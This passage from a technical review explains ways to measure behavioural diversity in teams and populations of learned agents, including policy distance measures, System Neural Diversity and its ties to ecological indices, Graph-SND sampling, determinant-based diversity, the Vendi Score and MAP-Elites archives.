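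Ravichandar and colleagues also replaced the ones and zeros in the matrix with measured quantities. With ones and zeros, an aircraft and a walking robot both get a 1 for movement, even though the aircraft is much faster. Each entry has an average and a variance, because traits can vary within a species. If nobody has defined the species, a clustering algorithm can find them from measurements of individual robots.

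The equation Y = XQ adds up the traits of all the robots at a site. When traits are quantities, this makes sense for ammunition or carrying capacity but not for speed, because adding more slow robots doesn't make the team faster. Ravichandar and colleagues therefore distinguish traits that can be added from those that can't.

Measured traits also make exact redundancy rare. *STRATA* includes an example with four species and four traits.

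| Species | Coverage area (m²) | Area of influence (m²) | Health packs | Ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 140 |
| 2 | 150 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 175 | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 35 | 30 | 140 |

Species 4 equals the sum of species 1 and 2 on every trait except area of influence, where it has 35 instead of 25. That one difference makes the rank 4 instead of 3, so no species is redundant under the rank rule. Yet one robot of species 4 could replace one each of species 1 and 2 in any task that sets only minimum requirements for these traits. Ravichandar and colleagues allow for this with a second type of assignment that doesn't penalize exceeding the requirements, and they define a separate diversity measure for it.

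## Measuring the distance between two learned policies

Functional ecologists start from a table of distances between species, and applying their indices to a team of learned agents requires a similar table of distances between policies. Balch's robots had few perceptual states and a single action for each, so he could compare them one state at a time. Neural policies usually output probability distributions over actions instead, and their observations can take infinitely many values. To define a behavioural distance, researchers therefore have to choose how to compare two distributions and which observations to compare them on.

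### Why comparing weights fails

Networks with different parameters can behave identically, so comparing parameters is an unreliable way to measure the distance between two policies, although it would be simpler. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the numbers passing through the network. Suppose a robot's speed is b × max(0, a × x), where x is the distance to its goal and a and b are weights. The speed is 6x when a = 2 and b = 3, and also when a = 6 and b = 1. Larger networks have far more of these equivalents, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings.

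Nearly equal weights can also produce opposite behaviour. If a robot turns right when c × x is positive and left when it is negative, two robots with weights c of 0.01 and −0.01 turn in opposite directions for every nonzero x.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also warn against comparing parameters. Yet they state that two policies at distance 0 under their own measure have the same parameters, and the robot with a speed of 6x is a counterexample.

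Knowing what agents were trained to do isn't enough to tell how similar their policies are, either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates trained policies with logical rules, then measures how much the rules differ in how they are written and in the behavior they produce. In one game, teammates trained for the same task behaved almost as differently from each other as from their adversary.

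### Comparing two action distributions

Suppose that, for the same observation, agent A turns left, goes straight or turns right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For agent B, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total variation distance is

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p and q are the two distributions and the sum runs over the actions. Here it is 0.2. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. If each policy always takes one action, the distance is 0 when the actions match and 1 when they don't, as in Balch's measure for actions without a natural scale.

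The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q measures how strongly, on average, an action drawn from p indicates that it came from p rather than q. The divergence from A to B is 0.126, but from B to A it is 0.161. Researchers who want a single number often use a symmetric form. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average the two directions, which gives 0.144 here. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) adds them, which gives twice that value. If A never turned right, the divergence from B to A would be infinite, and so would both symmetric forms.

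Neither total variation nor KL divergence depends on how far apart the actions are. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to move the earth into the shape of the other. The version in most measures of team diversity, 2-Wasserstein or W₂, is the square root of the lowest possible average squared distance moved. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions of a single number, such as forward speed, it is

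W₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If an action consists of several independent numbers, one adds these squared differences for each number before taking the root. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for Gaussians, which also covers correlated numbers:

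W₂² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁^½ C₂ C₁^½)^½)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the matrices are equal, the second term is 0 and W₂ is the distance between the means.

The choice of distance measure matters most when policies become nearly deterministic, as they often do during training. The table compares two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ. Their KL divergence is the squared gap between their means divided by 2σ².

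| Gap between means (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | Total variation | KL divergence | W₂ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.1 |

As the standard deviation shrinks, the KL divergence grows without bound and total variation approaches its maximum, while W₂ stays equal to the gap between the means. If the standard deviations differ, W₂ is slightly larger than the gap and approaches it as both shrink. The last row shows that policies with a tenth of the gap can have the same KL divergence if their standard deviations are also a tenth as large. Bettini and colleagues chose W₂ for System Neural Diversity (SND) because it stays bounded as the standard deviations shrink.

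A fall in KL divergence is hard to interpret because added randomness alone can cause it. In the table, raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 cuts the divergence a hundredfold, though the means come no closer. Hussing and colleagues wanted separate training runs of one algorithm to produce similar policies. Their method cut the symmetric KL divergence between runs about a hundredfold across 18 simulated control tasks, but it works partly by making policies more random. They therefore also measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100 steps. This distance fell sharply too, so the added randomness can't be the whole explanation.

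W₂ can be misleading when actions have limits. Many controllers pass each action through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. W₂ has no simple formula after that step, so Büchi and colleagues compute it beforehand. Two policies with means of 3 and 5 are 2 apart before tanh, but afterwards both command almost full speed and differ by only 0.005. Means of 0 and 1 are 1 apart before and 0.76 apart after. W₂ computed before tanh therefore ranks the first pair as more different, although the second pair's actions differ more. KL divergence and total variation avoid this problem because they don't change under any one-to-one transformation of the actions.

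W₂ also makes little sense for actions without a natural order. Hu and colleagues describe three agents that choose from five numbered actions. The first always takes action 1, the second action 4 and the third action 5. Treating these numbers as positions gives a Wasserstein distance of 3 between the first two agents and 1 between the last two, even though action 4 might be "jump" and action 5 "open door". Total variation is 1 for both pairs. Gower distance avoids the same problem with categorical traits such as nest type.

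### Metrics and the triangle inequality

A distance is a metric if it meets four conditions. It is never negative, it is 0 only between identical things, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Total variation and W₂ are metrics. KL divergence fails the last two conditions, and its symmetric form still fails the triangle inequality. For three Gaussian policies with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0, 1 and 2, the symmetric divergence is 0.5 between neighbours and 2 between the outer two, but the inequality allows at most 1.

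If the distance between policies is a metric, a few measurements can put upper limits on many other distances. A team of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, but if an engineer measures every agent against one reference policy and finds them all within 0.1 of it, no two agents can be more than 0.2 apart.

The inequality also supports proofs about training. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to find a set of varied policies. An engineer can train them all together and keep every pair at least δ apart, or train them one at a time and keep each new policy at least δ/2 from the earlier ones. If every search finds the best policy allowed, training one at a time earns at least as much total reward. By the inequality, an earlier policy can't be closer than δ/2 to two policies that are at least δ apart, so it rules out at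 most one member of the jointly trained set.

### Agents with different sensors or actions

All these distances require both policies to accept the same observations and choose from the same actions. For example, a wheeled robot with only a bumper sensor can't process a drone's camera image, and subtracting a wheel speed from a rotor speed gives no meaningful distance between their actions. Bettini and colleagues assume that the policies meet this requirement. *Graph-SND* (2026) restricts its method in the same way, since teams that don't meet it would need a map that aligns their observations and actions.

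Hu and colleagues try to remove this restriction. They pad the agents' observations to a common format and train a neural network to translate each action distribution into a distribution in a shared abstract space, where they measure the distance. They tested the method on fifteen simulated agents of three colours, each of which had to reach the landmark of its own colour. The policies of same-coloured agents stayed within 1.1 of each other, even when the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's readings. However, the distances depend on how the network arranges the abstract space, so a distance of 1.1 cannot be read as metres per second.

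Even when two robots are identical, their actions need a common scale before their policies can be compared, just as traits do when comparing species. Otherwise a turn in degrees will dominate the distance because its values are much larger than those of a speed in metres per second.

### Choosing the observations

Averaging the distance over every possible observation is impossible when observations are continuous, and most of those observations would never occur. In 2020, Parker-Holder and colleagues sampled states at random, but Bettini and colleagues object that this can test policies in situations that were not part of their training.

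For SND, Bettini and colleagues instead use rollouts, which are recorded runs of the team. They collect every agent's observations at every time step, feed each observation to both policies and average the results:

d(i, j) = average of W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) over all recorded observations o

Four agents running for 200 steps provide 800 observations for each pair. Because a single run may be unusual, the researchers average over several runs.

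As with Balch's measure, the result depends on the surroundings. Suppose two robots behave identically except at obstacles, where one swerves left at 1 m/s and the other swerves right at 1 m/s. W₂ is then 2 at obstacles and 0 elsewhere. If 5% of the observations contain an obstacle, the behavioural distance is 0.1. In a cluttered building where half of them do, it is 1. In an empty arena it is 0, even though the policies are different. Büchi and colleagues prove that the averaged W₂ meets every condition for a metric except that different policies must have a nonzero distance, which it meets only when the observations are varied enough to tell the policies apart.

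Bettini and colleagues argue that agents will probably have seen during training the observations that rollouts produce. That is true of the team as a whole but not always of each agent. If a goalkeeper and a striker have separate networks and no observations in common, every comparison gives one network an observation it has never trained on, and its arbitrary response counts towards the distance. A high value could therefore reflect specialised roles or only these arbitrary responses.

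Hussing and colleagues also use states from rollouts, pooled from ten training runs of the same algorithm. They argue that the states a policy reaches are part of its behaviour, since a robot that hops visits different states from one that walks. But each algorithm then has its own set of states, so two algorithms can receive different scores partly because they were measured on different states.

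In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation with unfamiliar partners in a simulated kitchen. They trained agents with partners whose policies came from reinforcement learning, then tested them with partners that followed hand-written rules. To check that the two kinds of partner differed, they used the Hamming distance, which is the share of sampled states in which two policies choose different actions. The distance between the 80 learned policies and each family of hand-written ones was typically above 0.5.

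This supports the claim that the test partners were unfamiliar, but 0.5 is less extreme than it looks, because two policies that pick at random among the game's six actions would disagree 83% of the time. The states also came from games that paired each partner in turn with a cook that acted at random. Such pairs may rarely reach the last steps of a recipe, in which case the distance would reveal little about how differently the partners handle those steps.

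### Comparing actions with outcomes

Policies that choose nearly the same actions can still end up in very different places. Fu and colleagues show this with an agent that crosses a five-by-five grid from the top left to the bottom right in eight moves. Two of the policies stay close to the diagonal. Their paths share four squares, including the start, and the policies move in different directions from each one. If shared squares are counted twice, the two policies disagree at 8 of the 16 squares visited. Another policy follows the edge of the grid and disagrees with one of the diagonal policies only at the start, which counts as 2 of 16.

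| Pair of policies | Share of visits with different actions | Wasserstein distance between visited squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two near the diagonal | 1/2 | 5.7 |
| One near the diagonal, one along the edge | 1/8 | 11.3 |

The two diagonal policies are four times as different as the other pair when measured by the distance between their actions, but half as different when measured by the distance between the squares they visit. One different action early on is enough to send two agents along separate routes, where they never face the same choice again.

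Actions can also differ without affecting anything. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated football player who stands idle far from the ball. Random actions by this player raise an action-based distance but leave the team's strategy unchanged. When the researchers added actions to a state-based measure used to train sets of four policies, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in one eleven-player scenario and from 2.7 to 1.0 in another. The number did not fall with only three players.

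One way to compare outcomes is to start two policies in the same state and measure how far apart they are at each time step, as *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) does. This method would count two robots on the same path as different if one set off a second later. Other methods ignore timing and compare the distributions of visited states. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* tests one that divides each measurement into ten bins and calculates the total variation between the distributions. Two paths that share no bins are then at distance 1, however close together they are. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes training methods that use it to push each policy away from its nearest neighbour.

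An outcome-based measure still depends on which parts of the state it includes, much as functional diversity depends on the choice of traits. Fu and colleagues first measured the diversity of their football policies by how widely the recorded states were spread. A set of policies that always passed to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for a set with four different passing strategies, because the players' positions influenced the score more than the passes did. They ended up comparing the order in which players received the ball instead.

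A distance between visited states can make a homogeneous team look diverse, because two robots with the same policy visit different places if they start in different places or have different teammates. An action-based distance avoids this problem because it is always 0 for identical policies.

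## Averaging policy distances over a team: System Neural Diversity

Once an engineer has the behavioural distance between every two agents in a team, the simplest summary is the average. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the mean behavioural distance over all pairs. For a team of n agents,

SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

where d(i, j) is the distance between agents i and j, and the sum counts each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs once. Bettini and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance between the agents' action distributions, averaged over observations from recorded runs. If the policies are deterministic, this is simply the straight-line distance between the two actions, as *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

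SND was inspired by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini coefficient also starts from an average difference between pairs, in this case between two people's incomes, but divides it by twice the mean income and so can't exceed 1. SND has no such divisor, so it has no upper limit and is measured in the units of the actions. It is 0 for a homogeneous team. Recording speeds in centimetres per second instead of metres per second would make the same team's SND 100 times as large.

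Bettini and colleagues list two earlier machine learning measures that averaged over pairs of agents, both from 2022, one by McKee and colleagues and one by Hu and colleagues. Both were for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. SND changed the distance to one that can be calculated exactly from the means and standard deviations that the networks output, so it works for continuous actions such as speeds and doesn't require drawing sample actions.

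The table of distances also shows how much each agent contributes to the team's diversity. Suppose three agents are identical and a fourth differs from each of them by x. The fourth agent's distances add up to 3x and each of the others' to x, so the fourth agent accounts for half the total. It would still account for half in a team of 100 where the other 99 were identical, but SND would fall from 0.5x to 0.02x.

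### Adding agents to a team

Bettini and colleagues wanted SND to have two properties that Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE) lacks. One is that the number of agents shouldn't affect the value if they are all equally different. If every pair is x apart, the mean distance is x for any team size. HSE for n agents is x log₂ n, which is x for two agents, 2x for four and 3x for eight.

The other property is that SND should fall as more agents do the same thing. Suppose n agents form n_c groups of equal size. Agents in the same group behave identically, and agents in different groups are x apart. Any two groups have (n/n_c)² pairs of agents between them, and there are n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ways to choose two groups. Multiplying these numbers by x and dividing by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in the whole team gives

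SND = x × n(n_c − 1)/(n_c(n − 1))

With two groups, this is x for two agents, 0.67x for four and 0.57x for eight. HSE stays at x log₂ n_c throughout.

The researchers checked both properties on the task where each simulated agent has to reach a goal. They first trained teams of two to eight agents with a separate goal for each agent. SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5, while HSE rose from 1.51 to 5.21. If all eight agents were exactly 1.43 apart, HSE would be only 4.29. The measured 5.21 is probably higher because the learned distances were unequal, and HSE counts agents as separate until the threshold reaches the largest distances.

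They then trained teams with only two goals and assigned half the agents to each. The formula's predictions below use the value of x from the two-agent team.

| Agents | SND, measured | SND, from the formula | HSE, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.91 |

HSE rises because agents with the same goal learn slightly different policies, and each additional agent adds a little entropy at the lowest thresholds. Both properties follow from algebra, so the experiments provide little independent support for SND, but they do show that training on this task produces teams close to the idealised ones in the algebra.

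A more useful result came from comparing teams of four agents that had four, three, two or one goals between them. All the teams reached the same reward, but SND fell with each goal removed and was close to 0 when all the agents shared one. If agents with different goals are x apart and agents with the same goal are 0 apart, the mean distance is x, 0.83x, 0.5x and 0, with the two-goal team split three to one. An engineer who saw only the rewards would not know that the four networks in the last team behaved almost identically and that one would have been enough. In a separate run with a single goal, agents that shared one network performed equally well and learned faster.

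### SND and Rao's quadratic entropy

SND is almost the same as Rao's quadratic entropy, Q. The only difference is that Q also includes draws that pair an agent with itself, at distance 0. If each agent counts as a species with a share of 1/n, these make up 1/n of all draws, so

SND = n/(n − 1) × Q

Büchi and colleagues note the same factor when they compare SND with their own measure. If all distances are 0 or 1, SND is the probability that two distinct agents picked at random behave differently, which is Hurlbert's probability of interspecific encounter.

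SND is ecology's mean pairwise distance. *Functional diversity through the mean trait dissimilarity* warns that this measure and Q can differ substantially when there are few species. The warning also applies to robots, because most experiments use small teams. Q is half of SND for two agents, three quarters for four, and 99% for 100.

Ecologists also know the property that Bettini and colleagues call invariance in the number of equidistant agents. *Effects of climate and environmental heterogeneity on the phylogenetic structure*, a study of flowering plants, describes mean pairwise distance as mathematically independent of species richness, and therefore also reports the total branch length of the family tree. A single SND value has no such second measure beside it, so a team of eight agents with eight different jobs can score the same as a team of two agents with two different jobs.

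The identity also explains why SND falls with redundancy. For n_c equal groups, Q is x(1 − 1/n_c), which doesn't depend on the number of agents, so the fall comes entirely from the factor n/(n − 1). This factor is 2 for two agents, 1.14 for eight and 1.01 for 100. Enlarging a team of two equal groups from 50 agents to 100 gives each group 25 spare agents but lowers SND by only 1%, from 0.510x to 0.505x.

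When groups are unequal in size, SND can rise even as a team gains redundancy. A team of three attackers and one defender has an SND of 0.5x. Adding a second defender gives the team a backup for its scarcest role, but raises SND to 0.6x. A team of 99 attackers and one goalkeeper has an SND of only 0.02x, although nobody can replace the goalkeeper. In these cases SND reflects how evenly the agents are split between roles. An engineer who wants to measure redundancy should count how many agents can do each job.

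### Whether ecological indices need predefined types

Bettini and colleagues rule out ecological indices for learned policies because such indices "rely on a predefined number of classes or species". This exclusion is odd if SND is itself an ecological index.

One of their own tasks is a good test of this claim. Four simulated agents row a boat, two on each side, and each can push with a force between −1 and 1. The same push turns the boat one way from the left side and the other way from the right. The agents have to steer the boat to a changing target direction, but they don't observe which side they are on. In the best solution, agents on opposite sides always push as hard as they can in opposite directions. The two agents on each side then behave identically, and the policy distance between agents on opposite sides is 2.

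Suppose training leaves a distance of 0.01 within each pair. The Hill number is 2 if the engineer treats each pair as one type and 4 if she treats each agent as its own type, so the objection is correct for Hill numbers, Shannon entropy and richness. But Q rises only from 1 to 1.0025, and the engineer doesn't have to decide how many types there are. Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity, with the similarity e^(−d), rises from 1.76 to 1.77.

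Ecologists have used distance-based indices without species for some time. Mammola and colleagues describe measuring the functional diversity of "species or individuals". Bettini and colleagues cite a review of ecological measures, *A guide to phylogenetic metrics for conservation, community ecology and macroecology* by Tucker, Cadotte and colleagues (2017). *Clade composition of a plant community indicates its phylogenetic diversity* applies that review's framework and selects mean pairwise distance as a leading measure of divergence. For an ecologist, the main obstacle to applying such an index to a team of neural networks would have been the lack of a distance between policies, which the SND paper provides.

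### One team on every measure

The table below gives scores for the boat's ideal team and three others. One has four agents on each side of the boat instead of two. Another has four agents, all 1.33 apart from each other. The last has three identical agents and a fourth that is 2.67 away from them. Agents with identical policies count as one type.

| Measure | Boat, 4 agents | Boat, 8 agents | Four agents, all 1.33 apart | Three alike, one 2.67 away |
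|---|---|---|---|---|
| SND | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Rao's Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HSE | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.16 |
| Entropy × Q (Twu and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.16 |
| FD (total branch length) | 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Hill number of order 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity of order 2, similarity e^(−d) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 1.54 |

For the four-agent boat, four of the six pairs are 2 apart and the others are 0 apart, so SND is 8/6, or 1.33. HSE is 1 bit of entropy for all thresholds from 0 to 2. For the similarity-sensitive measure, e^(−2) is 0.135, so each agent's average similarity to the team is 0.568, and the reciprocal is 1.76. The team is therefore worth slightly less than two completely different policies. (Twu's product, which uses squared distances, matches HSE here only because Q happens to be 1 for every team.)

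SND is the only measure in the table that changes when the number of agents of each type doubles, because the others depend only on the distances and each type's share of the team.

The three four-agent teams all have an SND of 1.33, although one has two roles with a backup for each, another has four specialists, and the third has three similar agents and one that behaves differently. Q doesn't separate them either, since it is always three quarters of SND for four agents. HSE and the Hill number do. HSE is higher for the third team than for the first because its odd agent is farther from the others than the two roles are from each other, but the Hill number is higher for the first because its agents are divided more evenly.

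Bettini and colleagues present SND and HSE as complementary, and say that the use determines whether SND's insensitivity to team size is desirable. It helps an engineer compare a team of four with a team of eight, or set one target for both. It is a drawback for measuring how many different jobs the team can do. The safest practice is to publish the whole table of distances with the SND value, as Bettini and colleagues do for several experiments.

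### Newcomers, duplicates and changing roles

Adding an agent with a new behaviour can lower SND, just as the second frog lowered the pond's mean pairwise distance. If a fifth agent joins the boat and always rests, at a distance of 1 from each of the others, the team has three kinds of behaviour instead of two, but SND falls from 1.33 to 1.20. HSE, computed with Balch's overlapping groups, rises from 2 to 2.52.

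Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, criticise the mean pairwise distance for this reason. They place 16 points in a unit square. The mean is highest, at 0.91, when there are four points on each corner, while an arrangement that most people would find more diverse scores 0.71. In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023), average similarity also failed to identify a random pattern of points as more diverse than a clustered one.

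Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose that a diversity measure should rise whenever a distance rises, change continuously with the distances, and rise whenever a duplicate is replaced with something new. The mean distance and Leinster and Cobbold's measure both meet the first two requirements but not the third. None of the 14 existing measures they examine meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both are too slow to compute except for small collections.

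Their third requirement suits a search engine or a program that generates candidate drugs, where a duplicate is wasted, but it is less suitable for a team. The best crew for the boat consists entirely of duplicates at the two extremes, and replacing one of them with an agent that rests would make the boat harder to steer. A mean that favours extremes is a problem mainly if an engineer tries to maximise it in a task that needs intermediate roles.

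Another difficulty arises when agents swap roles. Büchi and colleagues consider two agents with two behaviours, where each agent switches to the other's behaviour halfway through the run. The agents act differently at every moment, but averaging each agent's policy over the whole run gives the same equal mixture for both, so SND is 0. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that computing SND separately at each moment gives the correct distance. The zero therefore comes from describing each agent with one fixed policy.

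### Averaging over fewer pairs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team size, from six pairs for four agents to 124,750 for 500. Recalculating SND throughout training therefore takes much more computation for a large team.

*Graph-SND* reduces the computation by averaging the distances between only some pairs of agents. These pairs form a graph, in which each agent is a point and a line connects each chosen pair. If the graph connects every pair, the result is SND. Otherwise, the meaning of the result depends on how one chooses the pairs.

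If the choice is random, the result is an estimate of SND, in the same way that a poll estimates the opinion of a country. Suppose no two agents differ by more than D. With m randomly chosen pairs, the error is at most

D × √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For D = 2 and 495 pairs, which is a tenth of the pairs in a team of 100, the estimate is within 0.12 of SND with a probability of at least 95%. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs. The size of the team doesn't appear in the formula, so 495 pairs give the same guarantee for 10,000 agents.

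The actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound. In a test with 16 agents, up to 10% of samples could have exceeded the bound, but none did in 12 sets of 2,000. In a longer test, 100 agents with separate networks trained on the goal task for 500 rounds. An estimate from a tenth of the pairs stayed close to full SND throughout and took about a tenth of the time. With 500 untrained agents, sampling cut the calculation from 15.5 seconds to 1.6.

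In a run with 50 agents, however, making the measurement ten times faster shortened training by at most a few percent, because most of each round's roughly 52 seconds went to simulating the team and updating its networks. The method is therefore most useful for much larger teams.

An engineer can also choose the pairs deliberately, for example by connecting only agents that communicate or are close together. The result measures local diversity and can be very different from SND. In the boat, SND is 1.33 however the agents are connected, but the local value is 0 if each agent is connected only to the other agent on its side, and 2 if each is connected only to the agents on the opposite side.

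*Graph-SND* treats this as intended behaviour, on the grounds that differences between agents that never interact may not matter. But it isn't always obvious which agents interact. The two sides of the boat might never exchange messages, yet they turn the same hull, and the boat can be steered because they differ.

If the graph links all the agents, directly or through others, the local value for a heterogeneous team can't be exactly 0, because the triangle inequality implies that if every directly linked pair is at distance 0, so is every other pair. But the local value can still be close to 0 when SND is not. Suppose a boat has 50 agents on each side, and the graph is a single chain that runs through one side and then the other. Only one of its 99 links joins agents that behave differently, so the local value is 0.02, while SND is 1.01.

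Random connections avoid this problem even when the engineer draws them once and keeps them. *Graph-SND* includes tests with 50 to 500 agents where each agent had the same number of randomly chosen connections. With 500 agents, nine connections per agent were enough to give a value within 0.13% of SND, using fewer than 2% of the pairs.

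## Measuring the diversity of a population of policies or language models

Duplicates can be useful in a team, but in a population of candidates an exact copy gives the engineer no new option. A diversity measure for populations should therefore reflect how much behaviour the candidates cover, and the mean distance between candidates reflects this poorly.

Suppose three controllers for a walking robot differ only in speed, at 1, 2 and 3 m/s. The mean distance between pairs is 1.33 m/s. If further training raises the second one's speed to 3 m/s, it becomes a copy of the third, but the mean distance is still 1.33 m/s.

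### Diversity as a volume

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the mean distance with a volume. They describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, and turn the distance d between two policies into a similarity:

k = exp(−d²/(2l²))

The constant l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If l is 1 m/s, two controllers 1 m/s apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two that are 2 m/s apart have a similarity of 0.14. The diversity of the population is the determinant of the table of similarities.

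For two policies the determinant is 1 − k². One can picture each policy as an arrow of length 1, with k as the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The determinant is then the squared area of the parallelogram that the arrows span. For three policies it is the squared volume of a slanted box:

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

where a, b and c are the three similarities. The controllers with speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s score 0.35. With speeds of 1, 3 and 3 m/s, two arrows coincide, the box is flat and the score is 0.

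Parker-Holder and colleagues also consider a small decision problem with five optimal policies, four at the corners of a square and one in the middle. Replacing the middle policy with a copy of a corner policy lowers the determinant to 0 but raises the mean distance from 1.93 to 2.05, so an algorithm that maximises the mean distance would prefer the copy.

The determinant is less useful for describing a population than for training one. It is 0 whether the population contains one duplicate policy or consists entirely of copies. It also shrinks as the population grows. If every pair of policies has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 for two policies, 0.50 for three and 0.31 for four.

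In training, Parker-Holder and colleagues add the determinant to the policies' total reward. Its weight switches between 0 and 0.5, depending on which value has been more likely to improve the reward. They compared this with novelty search, which rewards each policy for its mean distance from the others. In a task where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal, their method succeeded in all ten runs, while agents trained with novelty search got stuck at the wall. The determinant may not explain the whole difference, since novelty search also updates one policy at a time and doesn't adapt its weight.

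A test with a simulated humanoid is easier to interpret. Five policies trained with the determinant reached a median best score of 6,091 over seven runs, compared with 5,654 for five trained without it. A humanoid that stands still scores about 5,000.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from the same kind of similarity table but produce an effective number. They divide the table by the number of items, n, and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure how much the items spread along independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the species' shares in Shannon's formula:

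Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If they have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The similarity function must never produce negative eigenvalues.

For speeds of 1, 2 and 3 m/s, the eigenvalues are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the Vendi Score is 2.29. For 1, 3 and 3 m/s, they are 0.68, 0.32 and 0, and the score is 1.87. The determinant is proportional to the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes it zero, whereas in the Vendi Score it only adds nothing to the entropy.

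| Measure | 1, 2 and 3 m/s | 1, 3 and 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Determinant | 0.35 | 0 |
| Vendi Score | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| Hill number of order 1 | 3 | 1.89 |
| Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 1 | 1.59 | 1.67 |

In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) prove that if every similarity is either 0 or 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly the shares of the different types. In that case, the Vendi Score is the Hill number of order 1. Putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula gives a Vendi Score of any order. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these give rare items more weight, and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

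In the table, Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity rises when the second controller becomes a copy. This is easiest to explain at order 2, where their measure is the reciprocal of the mean similarity and the Vendi Score is the reciprocal of the mean squared similarity. Squaring reduces a similarity of 0.61 to 0.37 but leaves a copy's similarity at 1, so copies lower the Vendi Score more than near neighbours do.

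The two measures also differ when items have several features. Suppose controllers either walk or hop, and go either forward or backward. Their similarity is 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0 otherwise. One population has two controllers that walk forward and two that hop backward. Another has one controller for each of the four combinations. The mean similarity is 0.5 in both, and Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is 2 in both. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. The determinant is 0 for both. No two controllers in the second population are identical, but the four vectors representing them span only three dimensions.

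Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but least diverse by Vendi Score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

Random noise scores high, so a high score does not indicate quality. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. The score also depends on the scale of the similarities, as Leinster and Cobbold's measure does.

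### Counting filled cells

Quality-diversity algorithms search for solutions that are good and different from one another. The best-known, MAP-Elites, keeps its solutions in an archive. The engineer chooses a few measurements of behaviour, such as a robot's speed and how high it lifts its feet, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. The algorithm repeatedly picks a controller from the archive, alters it at random and tests the result. It stores the new controller in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse controller. The usual measure of diversity is the number of filled cells.

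This is richness with cells in place of species. Each cell keeps only one controller, so evenness is perfect and the Hill number is the same at every order.

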